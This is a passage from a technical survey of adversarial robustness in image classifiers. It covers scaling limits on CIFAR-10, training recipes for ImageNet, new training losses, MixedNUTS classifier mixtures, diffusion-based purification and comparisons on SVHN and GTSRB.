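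The loss can never fall below 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76, or below 0.48 for perfect images. Training with $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, thousands of times as many as the best network in the study needed, would bring the predicted losses to 0.61 and 0.53, leaving at most 0.05 of further improvement in each case.

The formula predicted the losses for two sets of generated images that were not used to fit it. It did poorly when the fit included the worst images, so Bartoldson and colleagues also built a more complicated version that could handle them. Its floors were similar, at 0.55 and 0.52.

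According to the law, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate as computation increases. With 100 times the computation, the best network is about 9 times larger and trains on about 11 times as many images. By this standard, the record CIFAR-10 network of Wang and colleagues, with 267 million weights, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, had 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

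The best network in the study, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. These are 0.4 and 3.0 percentage points higher, respectively, than the previous record.

### The predicted ceiling near 90%

With perfect images and unlimited computation, the formula predicts robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to that would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

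That estimate is much less certain than the general trend, because it extends the curve hundreds of millions of times beyond the largest training run and assumes that nobody finds a better method or network. Small improvements have already appeared. A vision transformer that Huang and colleagues trained with generated images and diffusion features has 95.13% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.5 points above the WideResNet-94-16, though its robust accuracy is 1.7 points lower.

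The human study is separate evidence for a limit. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 model tried to label the attacked versions. The three people averaged about 64% on these images, 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered ones. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 images perfectly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very near the formula's ceiling.

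The estimate that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this calculation. A stricter count gives 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. For this count, Bartoldson and colleagues accepted an image as valid if two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%.

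Three team members are a very small sample, and the agreement between the two estimates could be a coincidence. Human accuracy is also not a strict upper limit for a network, because an attacked picture that looks like a deer to people may still contain traces of the original horse. Yang and colleagues showed that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are too far apart for an attacker to make them identical at 8/255, so the collected images don't limit a classifier to 90% accuracy.

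Nobody appears to have shown a similar ceiling for CIFAR-100, ImageNet, SVHN or GTSRB. The scaling study covered only CIFAR-10, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes that the study's best network has no CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that small attacks can also mislead people on ImageNet photographs, but say the effect on other benchmarks still needs study. CIFAR-100 might well have a lower ceiling than CIFAR-10, since a picture of a maple needs to change less than a picture of a truck before people call it something else.

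### The cost of attacks during training

Adversarial training is slow because it requires computing an attack on every training image before the model learns from it. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), ordinary training of a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100 took 4.9 hours, adversarial training with ten PGD steps took 24.2 hours, and ten-step TRADES took 40.5 hours.

Training with single-step attacks takes much less computation, and some of these methods work about as well as ten-step PGD. One took 5.9 hours and reached 62.0% clean and 25.8% robust accuracy, compared with 58.6% and 25.7% for PGD. Another finished with only 3.2% robust accuracy, an example of the failure Mądry and colleagues described, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack and almost nothing else.

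The problem is worse on ImageNet, which has 26 times as many training images as CIFAR, and much larger ones. On four H100 processors, Huang and colleagues needed about 2 minutes per epoch for CIFAR and 20 for ImageNet, even though they used ten attack steps on CIFAR and only three on ImageNet.

Training against attacks with few steps is less risky at the smaller epsilon used for ImageNet, but it can still fail. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, by Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, used one-step attacks to train the small and medium versions of its XCiT transformer. With one-step attacks, the large version reached 43.8% robust accuracy, compared with 45.2% for the medium version. Adding a second attack step raised the large version's accuracy to 47.6%. Training took between 19.5 and 39 hours on a cluster of 64 TPU cores (Google's processors for machine learning).

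### Recipes for ImageNet

Vision transformers normally need heavy augmentation, which means training on distorted, blended or partly erased versions of the images. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this hurts adversarial training. Their small XCiT had 71.7% clean and 28.7% robust accuracy with the usual recipe. They made three changes:

- Epsilon grew gradually over the first ten epochs, which added 0.7 points of robust accuracy.
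- Simple crops, flips and colour changes replaced the heavy augmentation, adding 9.4 points.
- A ten times stronger penalty on large weights added another 3.0 points.

The final network had 41.8% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher than at the start. This is probably because an attacked image is already hard to learn from, and heavy distortion uses up more of the network's capacity.

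However, the light recipe lowers accuracy in ordinary training, so it causes some of the loss in clean accuracy that defended models show on ImageNet, and the attacks do not account for all of it. The table shows clean accuracy for four networks.

| Network | Ordinary training, usual recipe | Ordinary training, light recipe | Adversarial training, light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 80.53% | 78.96% | 72.34% |
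| DeiT-S | 74.61% | 73.38% | 66.80% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 79.87% | 77.70% | 71.64% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 76.84% | 75.74% | 66.16% |

The defended networks score 8 to 11 points lower than networks trained with the best ordinary methods. The change of recipe alone accounts for 1 to 2 of those points.

Other studies of augmentation have had mixed results. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that CutMix and a method that blends two images made a transformer more robust on CIFAR-10. Rebuffi and colleagues used CutMix to raise a WideResNet's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.4% to 57.5%, but only when they also averaged the network's weights during training. Wang and colleagues, however, found that CutMix slightly lowered robust accuracy when they trained with a million good generated images. The simplest explanation is that augmentation helps when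 images are scarce and hurts when they are plentiful. Network size and training time must also matter, because the strong Swin-L described below was trained with heavier augmentation for 300 epochs.

Pretraining also helps transformers. On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues found that a transformer starting from random weights could barely fit the attacked training images. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way raised robust accuracy by about 16 points. Pretraining on 14 million images was no better than pretraining on the usual 1.28 million, so the benefit seems to come more from a good starting point than from the quantity of data.

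Huang and colleagues adversarially trained a ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, on ImageNet after pretraining it on unlabelled images. Adversarial training alone gave 71.9% clean and 49.4% robust accuracy. Although ImageNet already has more than a million photographs, adding four million generated images raised these to 74.4% and 54.3%, and the diffusion features raised them to 76.3% and 56.4%.

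The training recipe can make a large difference to the results of a single architecture. Mo and colleagues reached 74.4% clean and 38.6% robust accuracy with the Swin-B transformer. The most robust Swin-B on RobustBench has almost 18 points higher robust accuracy and slightly higher clean accuracy.

Singh and colleagues changed the architecture instead. They used a few small convolutions to replace the first step in transformers and ConvNeXts, which usually cuts the image into patches. Their ConvNeXt-T is 16th on RobustBench's ImageNet list, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*.

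### Larger networks and web-scale data

Larger networks have generally been both more robust and more accurate on clean images on ImageNet. Reznik and colleagues list four networks trained with the same three-step attack, three of them with similar recipes. A ViT-B with 87 million weights has 74.7% clean and 49.7% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images. A ConvNeXt-L with 198 million weights has 78.8% and 60.1%. The Swin-L of Liu, Dong and colleagues is about the same size as the ConvNeXt-L and has 79.7% and 62.3%.

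The largest gain came from AdvXL, the project by Wang, Li and colleagues that produced the most robust ImageNet model. That model has 71.0% robust accuracy, is about five times as large as the Swin-L, and was trained on nearly 800 times as many images as ImageNet contains. On CIFAR-100, however, large transformers and generated images have added little robust accuracy since 2023. Training on a wide variety of real photographs may explain the difference, but AdvXL increased the size of the network and the dataset together, so the published result does not show how much each contributed.

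Scale without attacks during training does much less. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They changed test photographs in visible ways, for instance by laying geometric patterns over them, adding noise or blur, or using artistic versions of the same objects. They then measured how often a model that had been right before the change got the image wrong afterwards. This failure rate followed

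$$\text{failure rate} = 55.5 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images}),$$

in percent. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, about 18,000 times as many, lowers it only from 36% to 23%. Even this overstates the effect of data, because the models with more data also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of 13.4 points. Careful selection of images also mattered. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed 10.3% of the time, and models with about 155 times as much training data did no better.

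Unlike AutoAttack, these tests use changes that are easy to see, and they don't search for the worst change for each network. A model that handles blur and patterns well can still fail on every image when an attacker uses its gradients, as RobustBench's undefended ResNet-50 does. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore show that ordinary scaling makes networks somewhat steadier, but not that it can replace adversarial training.

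### Do robust models see categories as people do?

If robust networks had learned to classify as people do, more scale might eventually make them as reliable as people. Reznik and colleagues tested whether they had, using the four ImageNet classifiers described above. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one that the first network classified as a lion and the second as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

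The majority answer of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time, while each network predicted it 49% to 51% of the time, no better than chance.

No network agreed with people clearly more often than the others, even though their robust accuracies ranged from 42% to 62%. The experiment's design forced the average agreement across the four networks to be 50%, so that figure is not a sign of poor performance. Each picture was made so that two networks gave opposite answers, and exactly one of them therefore agreed with whichever label a person chose.

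Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison by showing the same pictures to 17 other robust models from RobustBench, which had played no part in creating them. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, well above chance but 14 points below the 81.3% agreement between two people. The pictures are deliberately strange, so the difference on ordinary photographs is probably smaller. Still, the models had all learned to ignore small changes to an image without learning the same boundaries between categories that people use.

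## Can new training losses, combined models or purification preserve clean accuracy?

Only combined models have clearly preserved much clean accuracy while losing little robustness. On CIFAR-100, a method called MixedNUTS raises a robust network's clean accuracy from 75.22% to 83.08% and lowers its robust accuracy from 42.67% to 41.80%. Recent training losses typically add about two percentage points of clean accuracy on small networks and sometimes none on larger ones. Purification has produced the highest reported robust accuracies, but the tests were small and the attacks may have been too weak.

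### New training losses

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) measured how much altering an image changes the scores a network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. In an ordinary network, random noise changed the scores more on images the network then got wrong than on those it got right, as one would expect. In an adversarially trained network, PGD attacks changed the scores less on the images it got wrong.

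Most earlier work had assumed that adversarial training learns such hard images too little. Wang and Liu argue that it learns them too much. In their view, the network becomes so insensitive to the perturbation that training has no signal left for moving the decision boundary away from the image. Their method, RPAT, therefore asks the scores to change at a steady rate between the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$:

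$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x', y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\left(\frac{z(x_\tau)-z(x)}{\tau},\ \frac{z(x')-z(x_\tau)}{1-\tau}\right).$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. In the second, $z$ is the list of class scores and $x_\tau$ is the image a fraction $\tau$ of the way from $x$ to $x'$, halfway by default. Suppose the attack lowers the correct class's score from 6 to 2. If the halfway image scores 4, the penalty for that class is zero. If it scores 5.5, the score drops by 0.5 over the first half and by 3.5 over the second, and the penalty pushes the network to make the two drops equal.

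The measurement doesn't establish the cause. An image that starts near a decision boundary needs only a small change in scores to cross it, so small changes could appear among the failures whether or not the network had learned those images too much.

RAAT, a method by some of the same researchers, starts from a different experiment. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) selected the CIFAR-10 training images that a network classified correctly but misclassified after an attack with a tenth of the usual epsilon. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly changed the network's final robustness, and a suitably weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images instead made the network much less robust.

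RAAT therefore uses a weaker attack on images near a boundary. It also makes two augmented copies of each image, attacks both and blends the results. The network's prediction for this blend must match its predictions for the two clean copies, blended in the same proportions.

Both papers report the same baselines for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, so their results are directly comparable. All figures are averages of three runs, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack. Consistency-AT is an older method that trains a network to make similar predictions on two attacked copies of an image.

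| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| PGD adversarial training with RPAT | 58.22% | 24.88% |
| RAAT | 58.53% | 25.65% |
| TRADES | 55.39% | 24.51% |
| TRADES with RPAT | 57.50% | 25.05% |
| Consistency-AT | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| Consistency-AT with RPAT | 60.33% | 26.31% |

RPAT raises the clean accuracy of the methods in the table by 1.7 to 2.1 points and leaves their robust accuracy about the same or slightly higher. RAAT does a little better than RPAT when both build on PGD training. But RAAT has the same clean accuracy as the older Consistency-AT, and its 0.26-point lead over that method in robust accuracy is no larger than the variation between runs.

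The gain in clean accuracy from RAAT disappears on a larger network. With PGD training, a WideResNet-28-10 has 59.95% clean and 27.27% robust accuracy. RAAT gives 59.89% and 27.81%, and Consistency-AT gives 60.84% and 27.74%.

These gains are small compared with the drop in clean accuracy they are meant to reduce. An undefended 18-layer network reaches 72.92% on CIFAR-100, 12.6 points above the best result in the table. The gains are also small compared with those from generated images. The same WideResNet-28-10 design reaches 72.58% clean and 38.77% robust accuracy when trained with 50 million generated images. The new losses might still help a network trained this way, but the results above come from training without generated images, and gains from different methods often overlap.

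Both papers also rank defences by the mean of clean and robust accuracy, which gives too much weight to clean accuracy. An undefended network with 72.92% clean and about 0% robust accuracy would score 36.5, higher than two of the 11 earlier methods in one of RAAT's CIFAR-100 comparisons. The papers' second measure, the harmonic mean, avoids this problem because it is zero whenever either accuracy is zero.

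The same comparison probably overstates RAAT's lead over RPAT. It reports 56.92% clean and 28.08% robust accuracy for the strongest version of RAAT, and 56.43% clean and 27.63% robust accuracy for RPAT. Wang and Liu's own paper reports 56.84% and 27.68% for RPAT on the same type of network, which would reduce RAAT's lead to 0.08 points in clean accuracy and 0.40 points in robust accuracy.

*Generalist++* takes the conflict out of the loss altogether. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train one network on clean images and an identical one on attacked images. A third network holds a running average of their weights:

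$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\big(\gamma\theta_1 + (1-\gamma)\theta_2\big).$$

Later in training, the two specialists periodically restart from this average, which keeps them similar enough to average. The user runs only the averaged network, so the method adds computation during training but not when classifying an image.

### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

A simpler approach keeps both networks and mixes their answers. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, combine the probabilities of an accurate but undefended classifier $g$ and a robust classifier $h$:

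$$f_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x).$$

Here $g_i(x)$ and $h_i(x)$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to class $i$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the robust classifier. The mixture returns the class with the highest total.

Take an unaltered photograph of an otter, with $\alpha$ at 0.8. The accurate classifier gives otter 98% and beaver 2%. The robust one is unsure and wrong, with beaver at 45%, otter at 35% and the rest spread over other classes. The mixture gives

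$$\text{otter: } 0.2 \times 98 + 0.8 \times 35 = 47.6\%, \qquad \text{beaver: } 0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 45 = 36.4\%,$$

so the accurate classifier corrects the mistake despite having only a fifth of the weight.

Suppose an attacker alters another otter photograph so that the accurate classifier gives beaver 100%. The robust classifier still gives otter 70% and beaver 20%. The mixture gives otter 56% and beaver 36%, so the attack fails.

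The difference between the two photographs is the robust classifier's confidence margin, the lead of its top class over the runner-up. In the worst case, the attacker makes $g$ give 100% to one wrong class. The correct class $y$ still wins against every other class $i$ if

$$h_y(x') - h_i(x') \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

At a weight of 0.8, the robust classifier needs a lead of 25 points. Its lead was 50 points in the attacked photograph, while its wrong answer in the clean one led by only 10, which was small enough to be corrected. At a weight of 0.5, it would need a lead of 100 points, so its weight must always be above 0.5.

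The threshold should be lower than the robust classifier's margins when it is correct under attack, and higher than its margins when it is wrong on clean images. In Bai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer robust network, the margin averaged 77 points for correct answers under AutoAttack and 43 points for mistakes on clean images. A threshold between these averages therefore helps, but the margins overlap, so some images end up on the wrong side.

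The undefended network's confidence can't distinguish correct answers on clean images from errors caused by AutoAttack, because its average margin was 98 points in the first case and 99 in the second. This is also why the method mixes probabilities instead of raw scores. An attacker could push a raw score high enough to outweigh any fixed weight, but a probability cannot exceed 100%, so the weight limits the harm a fooled network can do.

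### Adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS

A constant weight is a compromise because the accurate classifier should count for more on clean images, while the robust one should usually count for more on attacked images. In adaptive smoothing, a third network sets the weight for each image from both classifiers' internal features. Bai and colleagues trained this network on clean and attacked images, using some attacks designed to make it favour the undefended classifier.

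In an experiment with smaller networks on CIFAR-100, this gave 1,173 more correct answers than the robust classifier alone on the 10,000 clean test images, but 404 more wrong answers under AutoAttack.

The third network resembles a detector of adversarial examples, and attackers have defeated such detectors by optimising against the detector and the classifier together. Bai and colleagues allowed for this by giving AutoAttack access to the gradients of the whole system and adding a component that targets the mixing weight. But they show only that the system resists the kinds of attack used to train it. A new attack that reliably lowers the mixing weight could do much more damage.

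Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, remove this weakness by going back to a constant weight. They make the mixture work better by changing the confidence of the two classifiers. The accurate one gives 100% to its top class and nothing to the others, so an attacker gains nothing by making it more confident. The robust one passes its scores through a transformation that widens the difference between confident and unconfident answers:

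$$M(u) = s\,|v|^p\,\mathrm{sign}(v), \qquad v = \mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{norm}(u) + c\big).$$

The normalisation gives the class scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding a negative $c$ and applying GELU, a smooth function that brings negative numbers close to zero, removes most of the low scores. The power $p$ then shrinks small values and enlarges big ones. For CIFAR-100, the settings are $s = 0.612$, $c = -2.14$ and $p = 3.57$, and the robust classifier's weight is 0.986, so it needs a lead of only 1.4 points.

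The following two sets of scores, chosen for illustration, show the effect with 100 classes:

1. A confident answer has a top score of 5 and a runner-up of 2.5. Without the transformation, the margin would be about 47 points. Adding $c$ leaves 2.86 and 0.36, which the remaining steps turn into about 26 and 0.003. The margin is now almost 100 points, so the robust classifier decides.
2. An unconfident answer has a top score of 3.2 and a runner-up of 2.7, for a margin of about 5 points. The transformation turns these scores into 0.43 and 0.02. All 100 classes now have probabilities close to 1%, and the margin is only half a point. That is below the threshold, so the accurate classifier can overrule the robust one.

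Choosing the three constants requires no training. Bai and colleagues attacked the robust classifier on 1,000 images, which took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and three hours for ImageNet on one GPU. They tried 512 combinations of the constants and kept those that preserved at least 98.5% of the robust classifier's correct answers under attack on CIFAR, or 99% on ImageNet. From these, they chose the combination that left the fewest confident mistakes on clean images. The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

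| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Accurate classifier, ResNet-152 | 91.38% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust classifier, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | Accurate classifier, ConvNeXt V2-L | 86.18% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | Robust classifier, Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
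| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS recovers 7.9 of the 16.2 points of clean accuracy that separate the robust classifier from the accurate one, and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing recovers 10.0 points but loses 4.0 points of robust accuracy. On ImageNet, MixedNUTS recovers 2.6 of 7.3 points and loses 1.1. The gain is smaller partly because the robust classifier's clean accuracy was already closer to the accurate classifier's.

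On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.27% and 71.07% for its robust classifier. Bunzel credits it with the smallest loss of clean accuracy of any CIFAR-10 model defended under the L-infinity limit, 4.27 points below the best undefended score. However, that loss corresponds to a clean accuracy of 95.23%, which is the figure for adaptive smoothing rather than MixedNUTS.

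### Is the mixture really robust?

Two features of MixedNUTS often make weak attacks fail. The accurate classifier's all-or-nothing output has no useful gradient, and GELU is nearly flat for low scores. Bai and colleagues therefore let the attacker compute gradients from a smooth substitute, which uses the accurate classifier's ordinary probabilities and mostly bypasses the transformation.

Letting gradients bypass the transformation made the attack stronger, lowering CIFAR-100 robust accuracy from 42.97% to 41.80%. Without the bypass, the gradient-free Square Attack found 12 vulnerable images that the other attacks had missed, but with the bypass it found none. A second bypass method gave a robust accuracy of 41.91%. This close agreement is reassuring, although the same team designed the defence and all these attacks.

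The margin condition is a further reason to trust the result. An attacker can defeat the mixture on an image only by fooling the robust classifier or reducing its margin below the threshold. The robust classifier is an ordinary adversarially trained network, the kind that AutoAttack tests most reliably. Researchers can estimate its margins only by attacking it, so the condition doesn't prove the 41.80% figure, but a stronger attack is unlikely to reduce it drastically. Adaptive smoothing lacks this protection unless the designer sets a minimum for the robust classifier's weight.

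Bai and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to test whether a mixture of an undefended network and a network trained with TRADES does better simply because it is larger. The mixture balanced clean accuracy and robustness much better than TRADES networks trained with intermediate penalty weights. A single TRADES network as large as the mixture was no better than the original, but it was trained with the old settings and might have improved with better ones.

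Running two networks takes more computation per prediction. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS needs 39% more than its robust network alone, and on ImageNet it needs about twice as much.

On CIFAR-100, a single network, the large vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, is only 0.6 points less accurate than MixedNUTS on clean images and is 2.3 points more robust. On ImageNet, the AdvXL model beats MixedNUTS on both measures. Either model could serve as the robust half of a new mixture, but the gain from mixing would probably be smaller, because a more accurate robust classifier leaves fewer mistakes to correct.

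### Purification with a diffusion model

Purification leaves the classifier alone and tries to clean the image first. The best-known version, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model:

1. Add random noise to the input, whether or not anyone has attacked it. In the usual notation, the noisy image is $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises.
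2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in small steps, which should rebuild the picture without the attacker's pattern.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Diffusion purification has to add enough noise to mask the adversarial perturbation but not so much that the object is lost. This balance is difficult on CIFAR-100, where the details that distinguish an otter from a beaver may be only a few pixels wide. If the noise removes those details, the diffusion model can reconstruct a convincing animal of the wrong species.

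Two other methods also use the diffusion model for classification. RDC first adjusts the image to make it more probable according to the model, then picks the label under which the model best accounts for the image. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is instead designed to separate the features that determine the label from everything else, such as an animal's colour or the background.

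CausalDiff describes an image with two lists of numbers, $s$ for the features that determine the label and $z$ for the rest. Its training loss is

$$L = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,s,z)-\epsilon\rVert^2 + 0.01\,L_{\text{CE}}(s,y) + 0.00001\,I(s;z) + 0.01\,D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term trains the diffusion model to rebuild the image from $s$ and $z$ together, and the second trains a classifier to predict the label from $s$ alone. The third penalises information that appears in both $s$ and $z$, and the last limits how much detail they can hold.

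To classify a new image, CausalDiff first purifies it in five small steps that make it more probable under the diffusion model. It then searches for the $s$ and $z$ that best reproduce the purified image, and classifies from $s$. An attacker's pattern should mostly end up in $z$, where it doesn't affect the classification.

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. They also tested CausalDiff on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

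| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-40-2 | 78.13% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, 50 million generated images | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| DiffPure | 39.06% | 7.81% |
| RDC without its purification step | 79.69% | 39.06% |
| RDC | 80.47% | 53.12% |
| CausalDiff | 65.62% | 56.25% |

DiffPure fails on both clean and robust accuracy. CausalDiff has the highest robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 14.9 points below RDC's and 9.6 below the adversarially trained network's. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training images and an older diffusion model. If the figures are right, RDC's result is more impressive, because it beats the adversarially trained network by 5.3 points on clean images and 10.5 under attack.

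### How far can the purification results be trusted?

The test probably used only 128 images, because every result for DiffPure, RDC and CausalDiff in the table is a multiple of 1/128. CausalDiff would then have classified 72 attacked images correctly and RDC 68, so CausalDiff's 3.13-point lead over RDC would come from four images. With a sample of this size, chance can move a robust accuracy by about 9 points in either direction. The sample is therefore too small to rank CausalDiff above RDC, but chance is unlikely to explain CausalDiff's 13.6-point lead over adversarial training.

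The strength of the attack matters more. Zhang and colleagues passed gradients through all of CausalDiff, including the purification and the search for $s$ and $z$, which is right because an attacker who ignores those steps is attacking a different system. But purification draws new random noise on every run, so a strong attack also has to average gradients over many runs. They describe averaging over 20 runs for a separate attack on CIFAR-10, but not for AutoAttack.

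CausalDiff has a random component and solves an optimisation problem for each image, and RobustBench excludes both designs. Its own results suggest that much of its robustness depends on purification, which is the hardest part to test. On CIFAR-10, it has 90.23% clean accuracy and 83.01% robust accuracy under the L-infinity limit. Without purification, its clean accuracy is 91.21% and its robust accuracy is 69.14%.

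A purifier's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. In the CausalDiff paper's CIFAR-10 tests, DiffPure has 89.02% clean and 81.40% robust accuracy against BPDA with averaging, an attack that replaces difficult steps with a rough approximation when it computes gradients. Against AutoAttack at the same epsilon, its clean accuracy is 87.50% and its robust accuracy is 53.12%, 28 points lower than against BPDA.

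Even AutoAttack may not be the strongest test. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned its use on purifiers because it was designed mainly for adversarially trained networks. They recommended PGD with gradients averaged over many random runs. CausalDiff and RDC need this kind of test on several thousand CIFAR-100 images before anyone can rank them against adversarially trained networks.

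*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) gave a network several noisy copies of each picture at different resolutions and combined predictions from its intermediate layers. Under AutoAttack, this defence appeared to reach about 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, higher than any adversarially trained network at the time, but the figure needed a large correction.

Later that year, a team that included Croce, Hein and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini re-evaluated it. They found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions hid useful gradients from the attack. Standard techniques for attacking such systems cut the measured robust accuracy by more than two thirds on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The original paper had also cited as evidence of robustness that attacks on the network produced changes a person could recognise as the target class,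 but the defence was easy to break despite having this property.

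## Are house numbers and traffic signs harder to defend than CIFAR images?

With the same network and training method, robust accuracy is higher on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, about the same on house numbers as on CIFAR-10, and much lower on CIFAR-100 than on the other three. The defense also reduces clean accuracy least on house numbers. House numbers are harder to defend in two other ways. Attacks change about half of the defended network's correct answers to wrong ones, a larger share than on CIFAR-10, and training at the usual epsilon sometimes fails completely. On traffic signs, average robust accuracy is good, but it is very low for some classes.

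The best direct comparison is in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which applies ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 to an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, SVHN and GTSRB. Robust accuracy in the table is measured under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Undefended clean accuracy | Defended clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost | Correct answers that survive the attack |
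|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 82.1% | 45.2% | 10.9 points | 55% |
| SVHN | about 98% | 93.2% | 46.3% | about 5 points | 50% |
| GTSRB | about 99.5% | 88.1% | 57.8% | about 11 points | 66% |

The undefended figures come from other work. The CIFAR-10 figure is Bunzel's result for an 18-layer network. The SVHN and GTSRB figures are typical of good networks of various designs, so the losses for those two datasets are rough estimates.

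Defending a network lowers its clean accuracy by about as many percentage points on GTSRB as on CIFAR-10, but the error rate grows by a much larger factor on GTSRB. It rises from about one sign in 200 to about one in eight, while on CIFAR-10 it rises from 7% to 18%. Even if the first error rate on signs were acceptable in a driver-assistance system, the second hardly would be.

Accuracy under attack is 12.6 points higher on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, even though GTSRB has 43 classes, so a large number of classes does not by itself make a dataset hard to defend. Unlike CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and dogs, traffic signs are designed to be easy to tell apart.

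A second study gives similar results for SVHN. In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer network four times on each of three datasets. Average clean and robust accuracy were 84.1% and 47.9% on CIFAR-10, 92.9% and 45.9% on SVHN, and 59.6% and 24.8% on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy on SVHN is 2 points lower than on CIFAR-10 here and 1 point higher in Sow and colleagues' results, so the two datasets are about equal by that measure.

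### Adversarial training helps less on house numbers

Undefended networks resist weak attacks better on house numbers than on CIFAR images. Crawford and colleagues attacked undefended networks with 100 steps of PGD, each time aiming for a chosen wrong class. With a perturbation limit of 3/255, the SVHN network classified 47.7% of images correctly, compared with 3.7% for the CIFAR-10 network. At 8/255, accuracy fell to 4.0% and 0.7%.

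After adversarial training, SVHN's advantage over CIFAR-10 nearly disappeared. At 8/255, the defended networks had 63.2% robust accuracy on SVHN and 61.6% on CIFAR-10. Crawford and colleagues also measured how large a change must be, on average, to alter features shared by several separately trained copies of a network. Adversarial training roughly doubled the required change on SVHN, from 5.4 to 11.5 pixel levels, and roughly quadrupled it on CIFAR-10, from 3.3 to 13.0.

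The comparison is not entirely fair to SVHN, because its network had 18 layers and trained for 20 epochs, while the CIFAR-10 network had 50 layers and trained for 200. But the remaining failures on SVHN also look harder to remove. Only 9% of the successful attacks on the defended SVHN network at 8/255 had little effect on its copies, compared with 37% on CIFAR-10, so few of the SVHN failures seem to be specific to a single training run.

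### PGD overstates robustness on SVHN

Many SVHN papers report robust accuracy only under PGD, which is a poor substitute for AutoAttack on this dataset. When Sow and colleagues replaced 20-step PGD with AutoAttack, the measured robust accuracy of their ordinary adversarially trained networks fell by 1.8 points on GTSRB, 4.1 on CIFAR-10 and 11.6 on SVHN.

PGD can rank methods in the wrong order. GAIRAT and MAIL give more weight during training to images near a decision boundary. The table shows results for 18-layer networks trained on SVHN at 8/255.

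| Training method | Study | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | Sow and colleagues | 93.2% | 57.8% | 46.3% |
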